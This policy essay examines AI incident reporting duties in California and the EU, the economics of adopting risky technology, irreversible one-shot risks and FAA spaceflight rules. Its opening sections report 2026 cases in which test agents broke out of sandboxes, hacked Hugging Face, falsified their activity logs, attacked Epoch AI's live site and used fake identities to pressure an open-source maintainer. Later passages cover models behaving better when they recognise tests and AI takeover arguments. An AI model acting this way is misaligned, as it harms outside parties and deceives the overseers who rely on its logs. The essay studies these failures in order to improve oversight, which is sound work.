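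In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on a person being alert.

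AISI published the findings itself, including its own errors. In some runs it had set the task up wrongly, so the instructions seemed to leave no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and the runs had no live monitoring. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

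AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed its targets were part of the exercise.

In both incidents, agents had very hard or apparently impossible tasks, a way to reach the internet and nobody watching closely. OpenAI published its finding about impossible tasks a month after AISI's test, too late for AISI to use it. But publishing a lesson evidently doesn't ensure that other testers apply it. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests models, could have used the finding. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that in October the company deliberately gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and twice returned to it after Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy.

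These tests were supposed to be the small, safe first stage. Volunteers in a phase 1 drug trial have agreed to take the risk, and a bad reaction normally harms only them. Hugging Face and the project's maintainer had not agreed to any risk. Epoch AI has since proposed that testers obtain informed consent beforehand, monitor tests while they run and report fully afterwards. Until testers can reliably keep capable agents inside a test, testing one partly amounts to releasing it to the public.

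### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California was the first American state to require reports of serious AI incidents. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
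- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

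At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage fell far short of $1 billion. The fourth category is more debatable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and according to METR's report, agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception of the developer outside such an evaluation, but a duty that depends on winning that argument is of little use in an emergency.

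AISI's incident was even further from the threshold, because nobody was hurt and the agent aimed its deception at a stranger, not its developer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI policy institute GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The table lists the brief's seven recommendations alongside what happened in 2026.

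| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach because the harm was too small |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Both incidents occurred during tests, before any release to the public |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI decided which dates and questions outsiders could examine |
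| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents falsified parts of their activity logs |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI volunteered its account, and California's attorney general then opened an investigation |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Trajectory Labs' agents attacked a real website two months after OpenAI published its findings |

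Most of these would have helped. Good records are particularly important because investigators can reconstruct an attack only from the records someone kept. Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Near misses are harder to write into law than the recommendation suggests. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have led to harm as a near miss, but agents may take millions of actions a day, and a duty to report every dubious one would produce more reports than the state could review. A legislature could instead require a report whenever an agent gains or attempts unauthorised access to an outsider's system. That would cover both incidents, but it might still miss the agents' first messages to one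 another in May, which in hindsight were the most useful warning.

Aviation handles this with two systems. Airlines must report accidents and the most serious incidents to federal investigators, while NASA collects voluntary reports of anything smaller. AI legislators could require reports of attacks on outsiders and encourage staff to report lesser events to a separate body. California law already protects some employees who report serious dangers, but these whistleblowers are accusing their employer, while most pilots who write to NASA are describing their own mistakes.

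The aviation precedent is also a reason to keep any safe harbour narrow. NASA's system mainly protects individuals, who do not control the airline's safety budget. A company with the same protection might use it to avoid penalties for its own negligence. A legislature could copy aviation's limits and waive the penalty only for prompt reports of unintended failures, while still allowing a finding that the company broke the law. It could also have the reports sent to a body that cannot punish anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services does not bring cases, but it may pass reports to other state agencies, so lawyers may well advise developers to write as little as possible.

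AI developers have nothing like INPO's inspections. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. No member sends engineers to a competitor for two weeks to watch how it runs its tests. AI developers compete with each other and guard trade secrets, so they would be much slower to allow such visits than electricity companies that served different regions.

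Several parties want stronger duties. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law a month after admitting the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California had to secure.

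### Why fewer reports need not mean fewer incidents

If these duties expand, governments will start publishing counts of AI incidents. A count can fall while incidents increase, but people will want to treat a fall as progress. The count depends on how many incidents occur, how many of them someone notices, how many of those the rules cover, and how often people report when they should. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and reports 60 per cent of them, then has 200 the next year and reports 20 per cent. The count falls from 60 to 40 while the number of incidents doubles.

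Reports in Denmark roughly tripled when the law made it safer to send them. NASA warns readers not to use its database of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to report.

Late discoveries also distort the AI record. In July KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and cautioned that other developers' silence did not show that they had had no incidents. By September Meta had disclosed an incident in which its agents gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover, so a count of incidents made in June would have missed it.

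A falling count in tests may also mean only that newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do.

Some comparisons are harder to distort. Airlines record flight data automatically, so their analysts can find a dangerous landing even if the pilots don't report it. An auditor could search a random sample of a developer's logs for incidents and check what share of them the developer had reported. The developer could also publish how long it took to notice each incident and how many hours its agents had worked, since incident counts need to be compared with hours worked, just as crash counts need to be compared with miles driven. In the Hugging Face incident, detection took more than a week from the first renewed internet access. If the next incident is detected in ten minutes, detection has improved even if the number of reports has gone up.

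California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027. It will cover a year in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems, but under the state's reading of the law, the summary does not have to include that incident.

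## When learning by doing is worth the risk, and when harm cannot be undone

People can learn from near misses and small trials with fairly little harm, but some harms appear only after a great many people have used a technology. In those cases, a government may have to decide how much use to allow before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful. Economists have modelled this choice for AI and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out whether AI is harmful.

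### Two models of when to adopt AI

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a single policymaker who decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Gans assumes that AI brings a known benefit, that it may also do greater harm, and that people can discover the harm only by using AI. Wider use makes discovery more likely, so that at 30 per cent of full use, a real harm has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered by the end of the first period. If no harm is discovered, the policymaker becomes more confident that AI is safe.

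Wide early use then brings the benefit sooner and exposes any harm sooner. If the policymaker can withdraw AI once it proves harmful, Gans finds that the best choice is either full use or none. Full use can be best even when the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit, because early use also gives the policymaker information. If use is irreversible, a policymaker who expects AI to be worthwhile may do better to hold some of it back at first. One who expects more harm than good may still want a limited amount, as an experiment. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, keeps the main conclusion that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible.

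Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting new technologies gradually. They assume that society learns over time whether a technology is dangerous, however few people use it. Any danger will eventually appear, so each year without signs of one makes it more likely that the technology is safe. When a danger does appear, some industries may be unable to stop using the technology. Early use puts more industries at risk of this without teaching society anything extra, so it is best to start slowly and speed up as confidence grows.

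In their numerical example, a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. The danger would take 20 years on average to appear and would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output. Half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. By Bayes's theorem, 20 years without harm reduce the chance of danger from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

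The surprising result that faster progress calls for slower adoption depends on the assumption that damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively few of them.

These figures are not a timetable for AI, because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so nobody gains much by adopting it early. In the slower-growth case, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no industry should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years. AI's users evidently see more immediate benefits, since at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that the true values are hugely uncertain, and say they assumed,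 mostly for simplicity, that learning does not depend on use.

Each assumption about learning fits some hazards better than others. Gans calls the alternative to learning by doing "lab learning", and expects it to work when the process researchers study stays the same in real use, as it often does with medicines or building materials. Testers can find out before a model's release whether it can write malicious code. They can learn much less in a laboratory about whether AI makes students lazy, because that depends on how students and teachers adapt over several years.

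### A worked example

Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it also does harm of 40 per period. Before anyone knows whether it is harmful, a period of full use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average, and a trial at one-tenth of full use is worth 0.2. Assume for now that by the end of the first period, any use reveals whether the technology is harmful.

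If the harm stops when use stops, full adoption yields 2 in the first period. In the second period, there is an 80 per cent chance that use continues safely and yields 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it stops and yields nothing, which averages 8. The expected total is 10, compared with 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 for the trial and 0 + 8 = 8 for waiting while outside research finds the answer.

Now suppose nobody can stop using the technology once they have started. A harmful technology would keep bringing a benefit of 10 and doing harm of 40, a net loss of 30 per period. Full adoption is worth 2 + 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 4. The trial commits society to only a tenth of that loss and is worth 7.6. Waiting for outside research is still worth 8.

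| Choice in the first period | Expected total if harm stops with use | Expected total if harm continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 10 | 4 |
| One-tenth trial that reveals the truth | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Waiting while outside research finds the answer | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting without learning | 2 | 2 |
| One-tenth trial that finds a real harm one time in ten | 2.8 | 2.7 |

In the reversible case, waiting is nearly as good as full adoption if someone uses the time to find the answer. If nobody does, waiting is the worst choice in the table. A proposal to pause AI development should therefore include a plan for what researchers will learn during the pause.

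The example also shows how much risk is worth taking to gain information. If nothing can be learned, full use is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If use reveals whether the harm is real and people can then stop, the limit rises to 40 per cent. (A formula in the 2024 draft of Gans's paper gives 67 per cent, apparently because of a sign error.) If outside research would find the answer anyway, the limit returns to 25 per cent.

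Irreversibility matters more the longer the harm lasts. Over ten periods instead of two, full adoption with continuing harm is worth 20, while waiting one period for the answer is worth 72.

The small trial does well in the second row because it is assumed to reveal everything while exposing people to a tenth of the harm, but some harms appear only at scale. If the chance of finding a real harm equals the share of full use, as Gans assumes, a one-tenth trial will miss it nine times out of ten. A clean result should then lower the estimated chance of harm only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. A regulator who then proceeds to full use has learned almost nothing, and the trial's expected value falls to 2.8, or 2.7 if the harm continues. On these assumptions, the best level of first-period use in the irreversible case is two-thirds, which is worth about 4.7. Outside research is worth much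 more, at 8, so it is worth paying a good deal for research that can find the harm without exposing the public.

Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that is harmless in the short term but gradually changes how people behave once it is widely used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may be another case. Hundreds of them shared what they had found, so a test of one agent alone could not have shown what they would do together.

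In practice, whether a choice can be reversed often depends on how difficult or expensive it is to switch. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might find it impossible to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans describes how private companies came to build light-water nuclear reactors after the technology was chosen for American submarines. Heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run and were probably safer, but light-water designs improved so much that switching became expensive.

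Developers can keep a model's release partly reversible. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, unless it has also published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Its customers can keep their old systems for a while in case it withdraws the model.

### Risks that may allow only one attempt

In the example, a trial at one-tenth scale does one-tenth of the harm, but human extinction cannot happen in part. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error. After such a disaster, there might be nobody left to apply what it taught.

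Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apply this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes the time before AI can kill everyone from the time after. Researchers can make and correct many mistakes before that point, but after it their safety methods have to work the first time. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines the time after as a situation in which "failure kills the observer". Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism, that failing on the first really dangerous try would be fatal.

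*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) gives historical examples of failures that could not be undone. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct faults after launch. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months in space and then exploded. Engineers had tested the probe on Earth and understood the physics and chemistry very well, but they could not reproduce those eleven months in space.

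The Viking case is particularly relevant to AI because developers plan to rely on being able to correct or shut down a faulty system. If the fault is in the means of correction, or the system can interfere with it, a reversible mistake may become irreversible.

The examples show that lessons learned in safe conditions can fail in dangerous ones, but not how often. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the bad update, so NASA had got a great deal right the first time. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA understood its machines far better than AI developers understand theirs. That is a fair point, and it makes the Mars probes too hopeful a comparison for AI. Still, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) regards important parts of the argument as open. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that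 an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

### How far lessons from weaker systems carry over

Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but argue that developers can study weaker systems first and use them to help make stronger ones safe. If dangerous behaviour appears early, people can examine it while it is still survivable. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay describes a "quantitative disagreement" about how much knowledge from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and says his arguments do not settle the question.

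Yudkowsky answers that weak and strong systems are in different situations even if their designs are similar. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because an intelligent thief would wait for the billion. Similarly, a weak AI may behave well because it has no realistic chance of succeeding at anything else.

The incidents of July 2026 suggest that some lessons carry over better than others. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what they were permitted to do when their tasks were very hard or seemed impossible. Judgements about which precautions are sufficient have not lasted as well, as the UK AI Security Institute found with open internet access.

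If a weak model tries to evade its controls, its developer learns something about the training method that will probably be useful later. The developer learns less if the model doesn't try, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence still, because some models can recognise a test.

Developers could study this more directly by publishing predictions about their next model's behaviour and checking them after release. If the predictions kept failing, developers would have a good reason not to proceed. Repeated successes would be encouraging, but they would all come from systems too weak to kill everyone, so they could not prove that the lessons would still hold for systems strong enough to do so.

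Critics also reply that harms may arrive gradually, with small disasters before large ones. Yudkowsky compares this with the German invasion of France in 1940. The battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them. Gradual harm is useful only if people can understand a warning and correct the cause before the next, larger harm. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning and the break-in at Hugging Face, but this helped little because the people in charge had not understood the warning.

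Neither argument is decisive. Developers clearly learn something from weaker systems, but nobody has shown that they learn enough. A person can find Yudkowsky far too confident and still want great caution, since in the worked example a 20 per cent chance of continuing harm was enough to make waiting for research twice as good as full adoption.

### What waiting can cost

Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people who might have benefited from a technology die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He counts only what happens to people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

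Simple arithmetic shows how he could reach such a conclusion. Suppose that someone expects to live another 40 years, and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,000 years, while an unsafe one would kill them at once. If they care only about their expected years of life, they should accept any risk of death below 96 per cent. This result depends on the speculative figure of 1,000 years and on the assumption that the choice is now or never. If a few years of research could greatly reduce the risk, most people would do better to wait.

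Bostrom does allow for this. His paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends in many cases moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then study the actual system, though the July incidents suggest it could be difficult to contain during the pause. In his post introducing the paper, Bostrom explains that he left out the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk. Someone who counts future generations would probably accept a much longer delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and says the race to superintelligence threatens his own prospects of reaching 65.

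### Whether to wait for evidence before making rules

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma," a version of the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that acting rashly is the more likely mistake. Once companies have arranged their business around a statute, they and others have reasons to keep it, even if the technology has changed. Some AI bills apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, a limit that many ordinary models may eventually exceed. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health people understood only later. The American steamboat law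 of 1838 also supports their argument, since Congress took fourteen years to replace it despite its faults.

They recommend that any AI statute expire unless legislators renew it, and take effect only when an agency has the expertise to enforce it. They think it would be even better for legislators to leave most problems to the courts, which can adapt old principles to new facts.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Microsoft, for example, never released a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to postpone regulation. They quote S. J. Green,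 a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that everyone who wants better evidence is stalling. Casper and colleagues caution against treating people who call for better evidence as a single group.

Their most useful contribution is to separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require information. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.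 The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) likewise argues that even if safety tests were worthless, legislators could still require companies to analyse risks and report the results.

Reporting rules are much less likely than technical rules to entrench a bad design, because they leave the design to the developer. Dickinson and Frazier note, however, that an American environmental impact statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and that reports achieve little if no official can evaluate them. Drafting matters too, as California's experience with the Hugging Face break-in shows. A legislature could meet much of Dickinson and Frazier's objection by giving a reporting law an expiry date and paying for staff to read the reports.

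Reports may not settle the matter in time if the feared harm has never happened before. The Center for AI Policy notes that geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in the 1980s, although it had been quiet for more than a century. But geologists had a well-tested understanding of volcanoes, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for superintelligence. Legislators will have to rely on disputed forecasts when deciding whether to act on harms of that kind.

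Waiting for harm and then compensating the victims is reasonable when money can repair the damage. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to consider the risk. But an AI company, like many steamboat owners, could do more damage than it could pay for, and if it caused human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

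### Who bears the cost of learning

The totals in the worked example add up everyone's gains and losses, but the company that gains from a technology may not suffer the harm. Suppose a company receives the whole benefit of 10 and bears only 5 of the harm of 40. It would expect to earn 9 in the first period and would still earn 5 in the second, after learning that the technology was harmful. Discovering the harm would give it no financial reason to stop, which is roughly the position the cigarette makers were in.

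Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that unregulated companies will usually adopt a risky technology too fast, and perhaps in the most dangerous industries first. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. One remedy they propose is to let companies use the technology freely where the possible damage is small, but ban it from the riskiest industries until a set date. This would limit who is exposed while society learns about the risks, though regulators would need to know in advance which industries are the riskiest.

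Countries also have a reason to let others adopt AI first. Gans points out that a country can learn from AI use elsewhere, so there is usually too little learning overall. As a result, people in the first country to adopt a technology may also suffer harm that others then learn to avoid.

Consent makes this kind of inequality easier to accept. Drug-trial volunteers and commercial astronauts agree to the risks they take, but people exposed to AI often have no such choice. A person who never uses AI can still lose money or medical records to someone who does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that much of the world is left out of the conversation about these risks, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI and 3.7 billion who don't use the internet.

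Nobody could obtain individual consent from billions of people, and requiring it would stop nearly every technology. Elected governments can accept some risks on their citizens' behalf, as they do when they license power stations. They have less right to accept risks for people in other countries, who cannot vote them out. Developers can also limit early use to people who have agreed to it, which reduces the need for consent from everyone else as long as the system stays within those limits.

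None of this works for a risk of extinction, and Bostrom's comparison with surgery is least convincing there. A surgeon explains the operation to a patient, who can refuse it. If a company builds a superintelligence, an 80-year-old who would gladly take the risk and a 20-year-old who would rather wait for more research are equally exposed to it, and neither can refuse.

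## When voluntary practices are ready to become rules: the case of commercial spaceflight

People who buy a seat on a commercial spacecraft can refuse the risk, and American law relies heavily on that. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from making rules to protect the people on board, except in response to an accident or a dangerous near miss. Congress calls this a learning period. Companies were supposed to try out designs, find out what worked and agree on standards that the FAA could later turn into rules. Twenty years later the FAA had made no such rules, and nobody had settled how to tell when it should.

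### A ban on rules to protect passengers

In June 2004 a small rocket plane called SpaceShipOne became the first private craft to carry a pilot to space. That December Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on such flights but suspended most of it for eight years. Legislators feared that early rules would favour one design before companies had tried the others.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) sets out the exceptions. The FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that has contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of death or serious injury. The agency must also describe the event. Even if FAA engineers think a new hatch could trap people in a fire, they cannot ban it until it has seriously hurt someone or nearly done so.

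Congress first set the ban to end in 2012, eight years after it began. It then moved the date to 2015, to 2023, in steps to January 2025, and most recently to 1 January 2028. If Congress doesn't change the date again, the ban will have lasted 23 years.

The ban has never covered people on the ground. Companies need an FAA licence or permit to launch, and one industry group had sent the agency about 13,000 pages of information to satisfy the existing rules. The FAA is still adding to these rules. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency proposed rule changes in November on aborting rocket flights and on the risks of reentry, and that a wider overhaul of licensing is to follow in 2027.

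Informed consent is the main protection for passengers. A company must tell them in writing about the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record. It must also warn them that there are unknown hazards and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers also waive claims against the company and the government. When RAND researchers asked to see the consent forms, nobody would provide one, so the researchers could not judge whether an ordinary customer would understand the risks.

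### One fatal crash in 51 flights

On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites had built for Virgin Galactic, broke apart during a test flight over California. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured. The craft's tail could swing upwards to slow its descent, and the copilot had unlocked the tail too early, while the rocket was still firing. The National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on Scaled Composites because the company had not guarded against a single human error destroying the vehicle.

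The crash was the only event up to May 2025 that met the conditions for a new rule, but the FAA did not make one. The law allows the agency to act after an accident but does not require it to, and the safety board had not asked for new regulations. The board's eight recommendations led to changes in the FAA's inspection and waiver procedures, and to a committee on commercial spaceflight at ASTM International, a standards body.

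That may have been a reasonable response to a fault in one unusual tail, but the broader lesson, that one person's mistake should not be able to destroy a spacecraft, applies to any design. In 2020 ASTM published a voluntary standard on how suborbital vehicles, which reach space but do not circle the Earth, should tolerate failures. The FAA could have used it as the starting point for a rule.

By May 2025, American companies had flown people on 51 licensed or permitted missions. No passenger, government astronaut or bystander had died. One of 36 suborbital launches, a SpaceShipTwo flight, had ended in catastrophic failure, a rate of 2.8 per cent, and none of the orbital flights had.

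There have been too few flights to show much about safety. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the suborbital failure rate runs from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. The other 15 flights were orbital and flew without a failure, but that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18 per cent. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the risk of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270, which the companies do by calculating the risk from the design. Showing it from experience would take about 810 flights without a loss, by the rule of three. Companies flew about eight times a year between late 2022 and May 2025, and at that pace 810 flights would take about a century.

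The total also combines capsules with rocket planes, so even a long record would be weaker evidence about any one vehicle than a similar record is for an airliner. If Congress was waiting for service experience to prove that the industry's practices were good enough, it could not have expected that proof within eight years or even 23.

### RAND's readiness assessment

When Congress extended the ban in 2015, it also ordered an independent review of whether the industry and the government were ready for a new safety framework, possibly including regulations. The FAA hired RAND, whose report, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), draws on published literature, available documents, and interviews with officials, companies and standards bodies. Companies disclosed so little that the interviews became the main evidence.

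Congress wanted a judgement on the industry's progress in adopting voluntary consensus standards, its progress on a set of metrics chosen by the FAA, and whether particular areas of safety were ready for rules or needed more work on standards.

Ligor and colleagues counted 20 relevant published standards and six in preparation. ASTM's new committee had published its first in 2019, on storing and handling liquid rocket propellants. But the industry had no common set of standards for passenger safety. Each company followed its own practices and treated them as proprietary, so the researchers could not tell whether any company was using the published standards.

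The interviews also showed that companies had conflicting incentives. They had a good reason to agree on standards, since a fatal accident at one could ruin business for all of them. But agreement would also suggest to the FAA that the industry was ready for regulation, so a company that did not want rules had a reason to delay. The FAA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, a 2023 report to Congress, attributes the slow progress partly to the absence of rules, because nobody had set performance requirements for the standards to meet. If both accounts are right, rules and standards were each delayed by the lack of the other.

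The metrics were little help. The FAA had chosen these "indicators" in 2017, in consultation with the industry, and set no targets for them. One was "the extent to which there is evidence of unsafe operations", but the FAA did not define "unsafe" or say how much evidence would matter. Some interviewees suspected the vagueness was deliberate, and the FAA said it wanted to give Congress "maximum flexibility". The table lists the areas the indicators covered and what the agency reported about each in 2023.

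| Area | What the FAA reported in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Why people fly | Mostly adventure, with some government astronauts on missions for NASA |
| Size of the industry | Three companies flying people, each building its own vehicles |
| Safety record | Every mission completed safely except SpaceShipTwo's in 2014 |
| Voluntary safety reporting | No appetite in the industry for a reporting system |
| Consensus standards | Less advanced than expected |
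| Compliance with standards | No outside verification |
| FAA's legal authority | Would follow when the ban ended |
| FAA's expertise | Helping to write standards and updating its own guidance from 2014 |

In 2019 the FAA concluded from these indicators that no part of the industry was ready. In 2023 it concluded that both the industry and the agency were ready. Flights had become much more frequent by then, so the FAA may well have been right. But the findings on reporting, standards and compliance could equally support the opposite conclusion, and the agency's industry advisory committee asked how the FAA had used the indicators to reach its conclusion. The indicator for legal authority was circular, because it counted the end of the ban as a sign that the FAA was ready for the ban to end.

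Ligor and colleagues asked their interviewees for a clear line that would show when the industry was ready, and hardly anyone could suggest one. Most rejected the idea of a single moment of readiness and thought some activities might be ready for some kinds of rule before others. So the researchers added five factors, adapted from research on energy technology:

- whether companies understand how rules are made and can take part
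- how certain it is that regulation will come
- whether rules could support both safety and new technology
- what rules would do to safety, costs and commercial secrets
- whether rules would be politically and socially acceptable

The results were mostly favourable to regulation. Companies understood the process, although small start-ups might lack the staff to take part. Many interviewees thought regulation was inevitable, and most expected Congress to act hastily if passengers died. Companies feared higher costs and the loss of trade secrets, but none could quantify the harm. Nobody mentioned political opposition, though the researchers had not asked about it directly. The main weakness was the FAA's budget. Information from one interviewee suggested that the work might need as many as 200 staff, but the whole commercial space office had little more than 100.

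These factors are a sensible guide to whether officials and companies could work together on a rule, but they give almost no information about whether the companies' practices reduce risk, and nobody outside the companies could check whether they did.

RAND nevertheless advised Congress to let the ban expire. Ligor and colleagues found no evidence that the ban had helped the industry develop standards, and they could not rule out that the industry would have reached the same point without it. They did not recommend a particular rule. Ending the ban would only let the FAA start writing rules, and the agency expected a final rule to take about five years. Starting early would also make Congress less likely to have to improvise after a disaster. In the meantime, they wanted the FAA to have more money, a committee with industry members to advise on rules, and a way to collect safety data without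 publishing trade secrets.

The argument depends on where the burden of proof lies. The researchers had no good evidence that the ban had held standards back either, so someone who thinks regulation needs a positive justification could read the same findings as a reason to wait. RAND's position is still stronger, because letting the ban expire committed nobody to a rule, while extending it kept the FAA from preparing properly.

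### The industry's case for more time

The companies flying people all wanted the ban to continue. In 2023 the FAA's advisory committee, on which they sit, said the industry would not be ready for rules until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and hold back technology that would make flights safer. He also described the FAA's space office as already overwhelmed by launch licensing.

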